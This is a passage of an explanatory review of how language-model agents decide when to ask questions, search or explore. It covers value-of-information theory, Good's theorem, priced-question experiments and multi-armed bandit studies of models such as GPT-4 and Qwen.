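# Information-seeking by language-model agents: what has been observed and what it shows

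## What information-seeking is and when it is worth its cost

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. A language-model agent is a language model that acts in steps through tools, such as running code, searching the web or messaging a person. It receives the result of each step before choosing the next. Information-seeking is any action the agent takes to learn something before making a choice. The agent can ask a person, query a source such as a search engine or a company database, or try things out in an unfamiliar environment.

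Seeking information takes money, time or somebody's patience. An agent that doesn't do it has to guess, and guessing can end up using even more of these. Researchers therefore need a standard for how much is enough before they can say that an agent asked too little or searched too much. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, provides such a standard.

### Agents and harnesses

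Definitions of "agent" vary, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has itself used at least two. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions as an agent, a definition researchers can apply directly to usage records. *Trustworthy agents in practice* instead defines an agent as a model that decides for itself how to achieve what the user wants, in a loop of planning, acting, observing and adjusting, until it finishes the task or needs to check with a person.

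An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory, instructions and step limits. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) notes that usage of the word "harness" is unsettled, and some developers say "scaffold" for much the same thing. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the general point that testing an agent means testing its harness and model together.

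The number of questions an agent asks depends on its harness as well as on the model. A model cannot ask the user anything in the middle of a task if its harness has no tool for messaging them. If the harness requires the user's confirmation before an expense claim is submitted, the model will check in every time, however sure it is. The same model can therefore look reticent in one product and fussy in another.

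### Asking, querying and exploring

People rarely spell out everything they want. A task is underspecified if its instructions omit, are vague about or contradict something the agent needs to do it correctly. A clarifying question asks the user what the task requires. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the request "book a flight to London", which doesn't specify a budget, a departure time or whether layovers are acceptable. A more capable model might guess these preferences better from the user's past bookings, but some of them are known only to the user. Answering questions takes the user time and effort, though, and if booking a flight means answering eight of them, the user may as well book it without the agent.

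An agent that doesn't ask can waste work, and the waste can grow the longer it continues. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that takes 30 actions to build a table for a quarterly report and then discovers that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. Asking at the second step would have prevented the wasted work.

Other gaps can be filled from a document. In an example from Anthropic, an agent files the receipts from a business trip, and the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent does not know the cap, but it can look up the expense policy on the company's shared drive, which takes a little time and computing. It first asks the user whether it should, so the lookup also takes some of the user's attention. According to Anthropic, the hard part is for the model to recognise which gaps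 it can close by research and which are matters of preference or intent that only the user can settle. An agent that gets this wrong will either pester the user about things it could have read or search at length for something nobody wrote down.

An agent that has nobody to ask and nothing to look up can still explore. For example, a coding agent may have to load a data file it has never seen. It could write the whole program assuming that commas separate the columns, or it could first run a small test on the file. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) built an experimental task around this choice. The test adds a step, a short delay and a fee for the extra call to the model. If the file uses semicolons, a program written without the test fails and the agent has to repair it.

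Exploration can also come before any task. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) defines autonomous exploration as gathering information without an assigned goal. The agent has a fixed number of steps to learn which places and objects an unfamiliar environment contains and what its own actions do there, and it writes a summary for later use. Exploring takes steps that the agent could otherwise use on a task.

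### The value of information

Whether a question is worth asking depends on what the agent would do with the answer. The value of information is the expected payoff of the best choice after learning something, minus the expected payoff of the best choice now. This value excludes the cost of getting the information, which the agent weighs afterwards.

In symbols, let *θ* stand for the fact that the agent does not know, such as the format in which a user wants a file. The agent assigns each possibility a probability *b(θ)*, and *U(θ, a)* is the payoff of taking action *a* when *θ* is the case. The best it can do now is

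$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, U(\theta, a).$$

If it asks a question *q* and hears the answer *y*, its probabilities change to $b_y$ and the best it can do becomes $V(b_y)$. It cannot tell in advance which answer will come, so it weights each by its probability:

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q, b)\, V(b_y) - V(b).$$

If each question has a cost *c*, the net value of asking question *q* is VoI(*q*) − *c*. Dong and colleagues turn this into a procedure for agents that talk to users. The agent estimates the net value of several candidate questions, asks the best one if its net value is positive, and otherwise commits to an action. They trace the idea to work by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer in 1961 and Ronald Howard in 1966.

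The formula does not measure uncertainty, since an agent can be very unsure of a fact and have no reason to ask about it if it would act the same way whatever the answer. The value of a question also depends on the stakes. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, a correct guess at an animal has a reward of 1 and a correct medical diagnosis has a reward of 10, so a question that improves the odds of being right by the same amount is worth ten times as much in the medical case. A rule such as "ask whenever confidence is below 90%" includes neither the stakes nor whether the answer would change what the agent does.

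The procedure looks only one question ahead, so it can miss the value of questions that are useful only in combination. For example, when an agent is choosing a file format, it may be useless to learn only which of two departments will receive the file, or only which format each department uses, even though the two answers together determine the right choice. Evaluating whole sequences of questions addresses this problem but is harder to compute. Ding and colleagues set up their problem this way, with a series of exploratory actions followed by a single commitment.

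### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information never has negative expected value for an ideal expected-utility maximiser. Such a maximiser updates its probabilities correctly on whatever it learns, then takes the action with the highest probability-weighted payoff. The information has positive expected value whenever something the maximiser might learn from it would change its choice.

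Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of Good's argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage's 1954 book. The argument is that an agent that has heard the answer can still do what it would have done without it, so choosing separately for each possible answer cannot be worse, on average, than making one choice for all of them. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that can give each state the tax regime that suits it best instead of imposing one on the whole country. By the government's own measure, national income cannot be lower as a result.

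The theorem covers only free information, meaning information that takes no money or time to get and requires giving up no other opportunities. Ahmed and Salow point out that Good therefore does not tell anyone to check a tax return with every accountant in town. Good himself wrote that the cost must be negligible. The theorem guarantees that the value of information is at least zero, but not that this value outweighs the money, time and opportunities given up to get it. It therefore does not show that an agent should search when every search adds a fee and a delay.

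In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms lists several other assumptions that also matter for real agents. One is that observing something doesn't change it. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. An agent that tests a delete command on live data makes the same mistake. Another assumption is that the agent knows it will properly revise its beliefs and choose what to do once it has the answer.

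Language models do not reliably meet that last condition. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that searching made models more accurate on questions that have an answer, but worse at declining questions that have none. Even a free search can therefore harm such a model's performance. Good's proof still holds for ideal agents, but whether more information can hurt a given model is an empirical question.

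### A worked example

Gulati and colleagues gave agents missing details partway through a task, including that the user wanted a CSV file rather than a JSON file (two common data formats). Suppose an agent must deliver one or the other and assigns CSV a probability of 70%. The right format scores 1 and the wrong one scores 0.

If the agent acts now, it should deliver CSV, for an expected payoff of 0.7. If it asks the user and the user always answers correctly, it will deliver the right format every time, for a payoff of 1. The answer therefore raises the expected payoff by 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so the agent should ask only if asking itself lowers the payoff by less than that.

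Now suppose the user is away and the agent can ask only a colleague, who gets the format right 80% of the time, whichever format is correct. The colleague will answer "JSON" in 38% of cases, correctly in 24% and mistakenly in 14%. After hearing "JSON", the agent should put the probability of JSON at 0.24/0.38, or about 63%, and switch. By following the colleague's answer, the agent succeeds 80% of the time instead of 70%, so the answer is worth 0.1.

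If a colleague who is right only 65% of the time answers "JSON", the probability of JSON rises from 30% to about 44%, and CSV is still the better bet. The agent would deliver CSV after either answer, so the answer is worth nothing, even though it shifts the agent's probabilities.

| How often the answer is right | Chance of JSON after the answer "JSON" | Best expected payoff after asking | Value of the answer |
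|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 80% | 63% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 65% | 44% | 0.7 | 0 |

These figures depend on the stakes. If delivering the wrong format does damage and has a payoff of −1 instead of 0, acting now has an expected payoff of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the perfect answer is worth 0.6. The agent should then be willing to give up twice as much for the answer, although its uncertainty is the same as before.

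Ding and colleagues multiply the payoff by a factor below 1 for each exploratory step, rather than subtracting from it, so a delayed success is worth less than a quick one. Suppose an agent's expected payoff is 0.7 if it guesses and 1 if it asks the user, before the factor is applied. If the factor is 0.9, asking is worth 0.9 and the agent should ask. If the factor is 0.6, it should guess. Similarly, a model should look up the answer to a factual question if its chance of being right after searching, multiplied by the factor, is at least its chance of being right from memory.

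### Too little and too much

Under-exploration is acting, or committing to an option, while further information is worth more than it costs. Over-querying is continuing to ask, search or inspect when the expected gain is below the cost. If a perfect answer about the file format costs 0.1, an agent that delivers CSV without asking has under-explored. If asking the colleague who is right 80% of the time costs 0.15 and the answer is worth 0.1, an agent that asks has over-queried. An agent that asks the user again after a reliable answer has also over-queried if asking has any cost.

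Researchers have their own names for these failures. Ye and colleagues use "premature exploitation" for acting on prior knowledge before learning enough about the environment. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* uses "over-searching" for the unnecessary use of search tools, which raises costs and can make answers worse. Such terms overlap with under-exploration and over-querying but don't always match them, because many studies count questions or searches without assigning them a cost.

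Success rates alone are not enough to tell which error an agent has made. The agent that guesses CSV will be right 70% of the time, and its work will then look perfect. It still under-explored, because it took a risk it could have avoided with little effort. Conversely, an agent can ask a question that was well worth asking and get an answer that only confirms its first guess. The value of information is what the agent can expect to gain before it knows the answer, so single outcomes are weak evidence of it.

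An agent's stopping rule determines when it stops gathering information and acts. Some stopping rules are fixed. Ding and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports, which they say always asks one round of clarifying questions before it starts. A fixed rule will suit some tasks by chance, but one round is over-querying when the request is fully specified and may be too little when the request is badly muddled.

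Designers can also overcorrect an agent that searches too little, so that it searches too much. Anthropic found when working on web search for its Claude app that testing only whether the model searches when it should may produce a model that searches for almost everything. It therefore tested the model both on questions that call for a search, such as the weather, and on questions the model should answer from what it already knows, such as who founded Apple. Anthropic reports that getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to both the instructions and the tests.

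Applying the standard requires two numbers that are often hard to get: the cost of a question and the agent's chance of being right without asking. An API fee is a sum of money, but there is no agreed figure for a minute of a user's attention, and a researcher who sets that figure high will see over-querying where another sees diligence. Agents can also misjudge their own chance of being right. Suppose that an agent assigns CSV a probability of 95% when CSV is correct in only 70% of tasks of this sort. It will value a perfect answer at 0.05 instead of 0.3, and will not ask if the question costs 0.1. That decision is right given the agent's beliefs, but it is under-exploration given the facts. Better reasoning about costs would not fix it, because the error is in the agent's confidence. Ding and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence on factual questions was a poor guide to its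 accuracy until they rescaled it.

### Why an agent might seek information

An agent behaves sensibly when it asks a question useful enough to justify the time and other resources spent asking it. Several explanations can fit the same action, so the action alone doesn't show why the agent asked.

The simplest explanation for why an agent seeks information is that its task requires it. For example, an agent that has to deliver a file but doesn't know the format is more likely to succeed if it asks. The agent doesn't need to be interested in knowledge beyond the file, and it has no further reason to ask once no answer could change its choice.

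Training may also have rewarded the asking itself. Reinforcement learning makes actions followed by higher reward more likely, and developers choose what to reward. Anthropic builds training scenarios that place Claude in ambiguous situations and reinforces the choice to pause instead of assuming. Ye and colleagues reward exploration with no task attached. They list in advance the places, objects and possible actions that a competent explorer should find in an environment, and the reward is the fraction of the list that the agent finds. An agent trained this way may explore widely because exploration was rewarded. If developers reward only success at the task, the agent may still learn to ask because asking helped it succeed. That is closer to the first explanation, though asking can become a habit that continues in tasks where it no longer helps.

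The most far-reaching explanation is that the agent has a drive to acquire knowledge. An agent with this drive tends to give up other things for knowledge across many tasks, without being told to, because knowledge helps it reach later goals. Skyrms distinguishes knowledge as an end in itself from knowledge for the sake of informed decisions. This drive is of the second kind, extended to decisions the agent does not yet face. Some philosophers and AI researchers expect such a drive because almost any goal is easier to reach with more knowledge.

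An agent that only has to look up the limit on hotel spending might read the whole expense policy for several reasons. It may expect another charge to violate the policy. It may have learned in training that reading documents to the end earns reward, or its harness may instruct it to read any policy in full. It may also be gathering information for later tasks. The record of its actions would look the same in all these cases.

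Experiments can distinguish between the explanations by changing the circumstances. If the agent seeks information for the task, it should seek less when information takes more resources to get, and stop when the answer cannot matter. A habit from training is more likely to persist in both cases, at least in settings that resemble the training. Evidence of a drive would be an agent giving up resources for knowledge that is useless now but useful later, in settings unlike any in which it was rewarded for looking. If an agent explores because it was instructed to, even thorough exploration gives no evidence about whether it has a drive.

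The question is therefore whether agents use resources to gain knowledge roughly in proportion to how much it helps their goals, including goals beyond the current task. Answering it requires cases where neither their instructions nor a reward for seeking knowledge explains why they do so.

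## Tests against a calculated optimum: priced questions and bandit tasks

In most tasks, nobody knows how many questions an agent should have asked. Some experiments avoid this problem by using tasks simple enough that researchers can calculate the best policy, or come close to it. The researchers set the reward for every outcome, and either deduct points for each question or make the agent give up rewards to get information. An agent can then lose points by asking too little and guessing wrong, or by asking more than it needs to.

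### How an agent can price a question

Dong and colleagues use the net-value rule from the previous section, with a language model supplying the probabilities it needs. In a game where the agent must guess which of 100 animals the other player has in mind, each turn goes as follows.

1. The model assigns a probability to each animal, given the answers so far.
2. It proposes five yes/no questions.
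3. For each question, it predicts the answer for every animal. Adding up the probabilities of the animals with the answer "yes" gives the chance of hearing "yes".
4. The harness adds the question and an imagined answer to the conversation, and the model estimates the probabilities again. The highest of them, multiplied by the payoff, is what a guess would be worth after that answer.
5. The harness averages this over the possible answers, then subtracts the value of guessing now and the price of the question. If the best question still has a positive value, the agent asks it. Otherwise it guesses.

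Step 3 corresponds to the formula

$$p(y \mid q, b) \approx \sum_\theta p(y \mid q, \theta)\, b(\theta),$$

where *p(y | q, θ)* is the model's prediction of the answer if *θ* is the truth.

Dong and colleagues tested the method in four domains with two models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first two are the animal game and medical diagnosis. In the diagnosis task, the agent chooses among 15 possible diseases, and the cases come from real conversations between doctors and patients. In the flight task, the agent sees which flights a user picked in five earlier rounds and predicts which of three new ones the user will pick. The shopping task adapts WebShop, a simulated online shop, by deleting details from the request, so that a request for a medium red Adidas t-shirt becomes a request for a t-shirt.

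The researchers compared the method with four simpler ones: never asking, always asking a fixed number of questions, asking until the agent's stated confidence passes a threshold, and letting the agent decide when it knows enough. They tried nine settings for the fixed numbers and thresholds and kept whichever did best at each price. This gave those two methods an advantage, because nobody could tune them this way for every new task in real use.

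### Results at different prices

The paper's best-known figure is an advantage of up to 1.36 points, which the abstract reports for settings where questions are expensive. It comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash on a mixture of the animal and medical games. At a price of 0.05 per question, the agent with the calculation scored 5.01 and the best rival scored 3.65. The published numbers are consistent with a total that adds the scores from ten animal games and one diagnosis, for a maximum of 20.

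The lead of 1.36 is the method's best result, and it came at a price of 0.05, the middle of the five tested. The lead was 0.34 at a price of 0.01 and 0.84 at 0.02. At the two highest prices the method fell behind, by 0.90 at 0.10 and by 0.96 at 0.20, where its score was below zero and it would have done better never to ask. The appendix also reports different scores for what seems to be the same setting at 0.05. There the calculation scored 4.05 and the agent that decides for itself scored 3.79, a lead of only 0.26.

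The behaviour of the agents that decided for themselves is more useful here. The table compares them with agents that had the calculation, at a price of 0.05 per question.

| Task | GPT-4.1 deciding for itself | GPT-4.1 with the calculation | Gemini 2.5 Flash deciding for itself | Gemini 2.5 Flash with the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 17.8 questions, 68% right | 11.5 questions, 74% right | 4.8 questions, 28% right | 4.2 questions, 15% right |
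| Diagnosis | 6.3 questions, 53% right | 8.0 questions, 78% right | 6.4 questions, 37% right | 7.0 questions, 50% right |
| Flights | 0.6 questions, score 0.20 | 0.8 questions, score 0.29 | 0.2 questions, score 0.22 | 1.1 questions, score 0.28 |
| Shopping | 0.9 questions, score 0.57 | 1.7 questions, score 0.61 | 0.6 questions, score 0.51 | 1.2 questions, score 0.56 |

GPT-4.1 asked too many questions in the animal game and too few in diagnosis. A correct animal is worth 1 point, and the model spent 0.89 points on questions to be right 68% of the time, an average loss of 0.21 points per game. A correct diagnosis is worth 10 points, but there the model asked fewer questions, stopping after about six with little better than an even chance of being right. The calculation corrected both errors. It also helped Gemini on diagnosis, but in the animal game Gemini spent 0.21 points on questions for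 a 15% chance of winning 1 point.

An example in the paper shows how a confidence threshold goes wrong in the same way. With a 90% threshold, the agent would have kept asking about an alpaca until the seventeenth question, although it had the right animal by the eighth. For a patient with abdominal pain, it would have stopped at the ninth question, 90% confident in a wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome. The agent that used the calculation stopped at the eighth question about the animal and continued to the thirteenth with the patient, by which time it had changed the diagnosis to constipation.

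The comparison isn't quite fair to the unaided agents, though, because the prompts that let the model decide when to stop don't give the price of a question or the payoff for a right answer. The medical prompt tells the model to stop when it has enough information. Neither the model nor a person with those instructions could have known that a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correctly identified animal.

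The calculation's success in the animal game is also odd, because it looks only one question ahead. If all 100 animals are equally likely, one yes/no question raises the chance of a correct guess from 1% to 2%, however it divides the list. By this calculation the question is worth 0.01, so an agent that pays 0.05 per question should never ask one. Yet seven perfectly chosen questions would identify the animal for 0.35 and leave a profit of 0.65. In the alpaca example, the estimated value at the first question was 0.26. The model probably overestimates how sure it will be after the answer, and this error happens to make up for the short horizon. The optimum in these tests is an approximation that may be accurate partly by luck.

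### Open-ended requests and users who correct mistakes

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, September 2026) extended the approach to requests in ordinary language, which don't come with a list of 100 possible meanings. In its method, REVOIR, the model writes five interpretations of the request and rates how well each fits the conversation. It then proposes five questions, predicts the user's reply to each under every interpretation, and drafts the answer it would give after that reply. Another call to the model scores each draft against the corresponding interpretation. The harness averages the scores, subtracts a length penalty for each message, and compares the result with answering immediately. The penalty is zero up to a word limit, then rises to 1 at twice that limit.

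Unlike earlier methods, REVOIR also takes into account that a user can often correct a wrong answer. Suppose that an immediate answer would score 0.5 on average and that a clarifying question would raise this to 0.9. If the first answer is final, the question adds 0.4. But suppose the user would correct the answer 40% of the time, and that the corrected answer would score 0.9. Answering at once is then worth 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.86, and the question adds only 0.04. If reading and answering the question takes more effort than making a correction, the agent shouldn't ask.

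The first test used ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. A simulated user meant one particular version, and a second model scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The unaided agents reasoned in text before each step and chose for themselves whether to ask or answer.

GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, asked very few clarifying questions when left to decide for itself, and its answers were less correct than with REVOIR. When the researchers raised its reasoning effort above "low", it asked hardly any, and correctness didn't improve consistently. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model uses the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to decide whether to ask first.

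Llama 3.1 8B, an older and smaller model, made the opposite error and asked too many questions. On its own, it asked 3.8 questions on average and scored 0.541. With REVOIR at its tightest word limits, it asked 1.9 and scored 0.537, so about half of its questions added almost nothing to the score. Questions became much less valuable when the user could correct mistakes. The agent with REVOIR then cut its questions from 1.9 to 1.0, but the unaided agent raised them from 3.8 to 4.5. This change in the wrong direction is a clearer sign than any single count that the model wasn't calculating the value of its questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, asked few questions to begin with and almost stopped asking once it could expect corrections.

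All these scores lie within a narrow range. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.495 with no questions and 0.619 when the researchers gave it the right answer to rephrase. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite avoided asking which version of the film the user meant by listing the actors from four versions at once. With its reasoning setting raised, its direct answers scored higher than any method that asked questions, because the scoring doesn't penalise length. An agent that can cover every meaning in one reply therefore has little reason to ask which one the user meant.

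The second test, ADAPT, is a simulated household in which the agent prepares meals for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Using Llama 3.1 70B, REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences for users like those in its examples and 56% for new ones. A model that other researchers had trained specifically to ask questions in this task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. An agent that always asked did about six points worse than REVOIR. The penalty per question was only 0.0005, so it can't explain the difference. Many of the other agents' questions didn't change what they cooked.

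Both tests used simulated users. As a check, nine people read logged conversations from the first test and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. Their judgments matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases. The simulated user was stricter, so early answers look slightly worse than they would with real people.

A related method replaces the value of information with expected information gain, the amount by which an answer should reduce the agent's uncertainty. In *The Curious Language Model*, Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues (2025) used this quantity minus a cost to choose among questions, tests and literature searches in simulated diagnosis. This led to accurate diagnoses at lower cost than simpler strategies. But information gain doesn't measure whether the answer matters. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini ask questions to reduce uncertainty, it needed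 1.3 to 2.8 times as many as with REVOIR to reach about the same correctness.

### What it means that the calculation comes from outside

In all these methods, the same language model estimates the probabilities, predicts the answers and, in REVOIR, scores the drafts. The harness only multiplies, adds and compares these estimates. An agent that performs better with the harness must therefore have already had much of the relevant knowledge but failed to use it when deciding on its own.

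The models may have failed because they lack the disposition to weigh what an answer is worth against what it costs, or because nobody told the unaided agents in Dong and colleagues' games what a question cost. To separate these explanations, researchers could tell an unaided agent the price and the payoffs, then change them and see whether it asks more or fewer questions. Later sections describe some experiments, on failing searches and on paid inspections, that do attach a price to information.

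A few lines of code in the harness determine when the agent stops, so the agent's better behaviour isn't evidence that the model itself values knowledge in proportion to its usefulness. The poor behaviour of the unaided agents isn't strong evidence about today's best models either, because GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash date from 2025 and the newer models in the REVOIR tests are small, cheap ones.

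### Bandits, regret and the upper confidence bound

A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which an agent chooses repeatedly among several options, or arms, with unknown average payoffs. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. After each choice, the agent sees only the payoff of the arm it pulled. The goal is to maximize the total payoff, so the agent has to balance exploitation, which is pulling the arm that looks best so far, with exploration, which is pulling a less familiar arm to learn whether it may be better. When the agent explores, it gives up the higher immediate payoff it expects from the arm that looks best.

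Regret measures how much an agent has lost by not knowing the best arm from the start. If *μ\** is the average payoff of the best arm and *μ* with the subscript *a<sub>t</sub>* is that of the arm pulled in round *t*, the regret after *T* rounds is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\right).$$

Suppose one arm succeeds 50% of the time and another 70%. An agent with 50 pulls tries each arm once, then uses whichever succeeded for the remaining 48 pulls, choosing at random if both or neither did. The probability that only the worse arm succeeds is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The agent then keeps using that arm and can expect 48 × 0.2 = 9.6 fewer successes than with the better one. Both arms succeed or both fail half the time, so the agent ends up with the worse arm in 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 40% of cases overall.

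It can do better by trying each arm more often before it settles, up to a point.

| Tries of each arm before settling | Chance of settling on the worse arm | Expected regret over 50 pulls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 4.0 |
| 5 | 26% | 3.1 |
| 10 | 18% | 3.1 |
| 25 | never settles | 5.0 |

An agent that settles on an option after one try explores too little, but in this example it still does better than an agent that explores too much by dividing all 50 pulls equally. A researcher who knows the payoffs can see which error an agent made and how much reward it lost.

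Better policies don't fix the number of tries in advance. The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, of which Peter Auer and two co-authors published the standard version in 2002, gives each arm a bonus for being unfamiliar. In each round the agent pulls the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat{\mu}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_i}},$$

where the first term is the arm's average payoff so far, *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number of times the agent has pulled it, *t* is the number of rounds so far, and *c* sets the strength of the bonus. Suppose that after ten pulls arm A has paid six times out of nine and arm B has failed on its only try. With *c* = 1, A scores 0.67 + 0.51 = 1.17 and B scores 0 + 1.52 = 1.52, so the agent tries B again. If B fails a second time, its score drops to 1.09 and A's rises to 1.18, and the agent returns to A. A "greedy" agent, which always pulls the arm with the best average,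 would never have given B a second chance.

Most studies of language models use UCB as the standard of comparison. It isn't the exact optimum, but its regret is guaranteed to grow more and more slowly, whereas an agent stuck on a worse arm adds the same expected regret in every round.

### Early commitment in older models

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, the reference point for this research. The model read a description of five buttons and the results so far, then chose a button. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. The researchers tried 32 versions of the prompt, which differed in features such as whether they hinted at the need to explore, listed every past result or only the averages, and let the model reason before answering.

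The only satisfactory configuration was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of each button's average, and instructions to reason step by step. Most of the others stopped exploring too soon. With the most basic prompt, GPT-4 never chose the best button in the second half of a 100-round game in 5 of 10 runs. In a longer test of 500 rounds, it abandoned the best button for good in more than 60% of runs. GPT-4 failed in the opposite way when it had to state a probability for each button. It then spread its choices almost evenly and never concentrated on the better one.

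The rewards alone would have hidden much of this. Over 100 rounds, GPT-4 with the basic prompt typically earned more than UCB, because the runs that happened to settle on the best button wasted no rounds on the others. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore counted how often the agent dropped the best button for good, which can be detected with far fewer runs than a difference in average reward.

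Two later studies of models from the same period are consistent with this. In *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024) found that Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, soon settled on one of two buttons when both gave the same average reward. This did no harm there, but Mixtral also settled early when one button was slightly better, and often chose the worse one. Making its output more random didn't help.

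Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, changed only the wording of the goal. They told models to maximise reward either by pulling the best arm or by finding out which arm was best. The second wording led to much better exploration. With it, GPT-4 performed about as well as UCB when the two arms differed by at least 40 percentage points, though it struggled when they differed by 20. Exploration that depends on such an instruction is not evidence of a drive to acquire knowledge.

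### Choosing between peers

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, July 2026) put the same problem in a more practical form. A model delegated simple sums, such as 10 + 32, to one of two peers. Peer A answered correctly 60% of the time and peer B 50%. Before each choice, the model saw how often it had asked each peer and how often that peer had been right. The prompt also mentioned that a peer with very few attempts might be under-explored. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each played 30 runs of 50 rounds.

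In most runs, all three committed to a choice within the first few rounds, picking peer A either nearly every time or hardly ever. They did so even though the prompt contained the hint and the summary that had helped GPT-4 two years before. UCB's runs formed a single cluster that leaned towards the better peer.

However, settling on the worse peer is weak evidence of a mistake when the peers are this similar. Even an agent that asked each of them 25 times would find B ahead about 20% of the time, and choosing B in all 50 rounds loses only five correct answers on average. The variations with a larger gap provide stronger evidence. When A was right only 10% of the time and B still 50%, Qwen often gave nearly all the questions to A, which any reasonable amount of testing would have prevented. GPT-5 explored more than the other two, but it also often settled on a peer after little testing.

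Choi and colleagues also ran a larger experiment in which GPT-5 and three small models consulted each other on difficult science questions. GPT-5 consulted Qwen in 294 of 297 interactions. Qwen may have been the best of the three, but GPT-5 had hardly tried the others and couldn't have known. In another experiment, ten copies of Qwen each held a different document, and which documents were useful changed from question to question. Agents prompted to balance exploration and exploitation did worse than agents that picked a peer at random. Agents did much better when a version of UCB chose their peers.

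### Exploration or arithmetic?

An agent playing a bandit described in text has to keep a tally over dozens of rounds, know a sensible rule for when to try a neglected arm, and carry out the rule correctly. If it fails at any of these, it will look as if it doesn't explore. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found a hint of this in the one configuration where GPT-4 did well. When they replaced the averages with the raw list of results, the share of runs in which GPT-4 never chose the best arm in the second half of the game rose from 3% to 12%.

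Choi and colleagues tried to separate the parts of the problem, using Qwen2.5-7B and peers that were right 60% and 40% of the time. They counted a run as locked in if the model chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds. This happened in 50% of runs with the ordinary prompt and in 23% when the prompt included the UCB formula. It never happened when a calculator worked out the scores and the model only had to read them.

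About half of the failures went away once the model had an explicit rule, and the rest went away once it no longer had to do the arithmetic. Arithmetic was therefore a real part of the problem for this small model from 2024. The improvement from the rule matters more here, because the model already had the averages and a reminder about neglected peers. Success with the calculator shows only that the model can pick the higher of two numbers, since the exploration then comes from outside the model, as it does with priced questions.

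An agent that can run code could write such a calculator in a few lines. Most working agents can run code, but none of these bandit experiments let the model do so. If an agent chose to write a calculator without being told to, we would learn more about how it approaches information than we would from many more rounds of choosing buttons without code.

The wording of a task also affects how models perform. In *Semantic Bandits* (August 2026), Austin, Suleman and Cheung gave the same three-armed problem different labels. They measured regret on a scale from 0, for always choosing the best arm, to 1, for always choosing the worst. When the labels were random strings of letters and digits, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.15 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.16, about the same as UCB. These models can evidently explore a simple bandit, though this one was easy because each arm gave a fixed reward and one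 try was enough to learn it.

The researchers then called the worst arm "Highest" and the best arm "Lowest". Qwen's regret rose to 0.79 and Gemini's to 0.27. With honest labels, Qwen's regret was zero because it went straight to the best arm without exploring. Checking the other arms would have taken two pulls, which Qwen mostly didn't make, although trusting a label is reasonable outside an experiment, where something called "Highest" usually is the highest. Models explored much more, however, when every arm lost points than when every arm gained them, even with the same differences between the arms. Austin and colleagues think that models judge payoffs against a scale learned from their training data, and so settle for any positive number.

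A model's score on a text bandit task depends on how well it explores, how well it keeps track of past rewards, and what it assumes the words in the prompt mean. Randomizing the labels, listing each option's average reward in the prompt and providing a calculator remove much of the effect of bookkeeping and wording. If the model still settles on one option too early under those conditions, the problem is in how it explores.

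### Models released since mid-2026

No one seems to have published a standard bandit experiment on a model released since mid-2026. The newest models in the studies above are small ones such as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and the most capable is GPT-5, from 2025. It is therefore unclear whether the current leading models still show early lock-in.

The nearest result is *Explore or Confirm?* (October 2026), which tested GPT-6.1 Sol, released that September, along with Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two older models. The agents had to divide noisy measurements between trying something new and repeating a measurement to confirm it, which is close to the choice in a bandit task. The paper concludes that they divide them badly. However, the prompt in the main comparison didn't mention measurement error or that measurements could be repeated. GPT-6.1 Sol also ran at its lowest reasoning setting, and on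 at least half of its calls it did no reasoning before choosing.

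## Benchmarks that withhold information the user could supply

Researchers can't calculate the best policy for most paid work, because nobody can list everything a request to fix software might mean or predict how much harm a wrong guess would do. Instead, they take tasks that models can already solve, remove some of the necessary facts or make them vague, and give those facts to a simulated user. If an agent passes the complete version of a task but fails the incomplete one, it probably didn't ask for what it needed.

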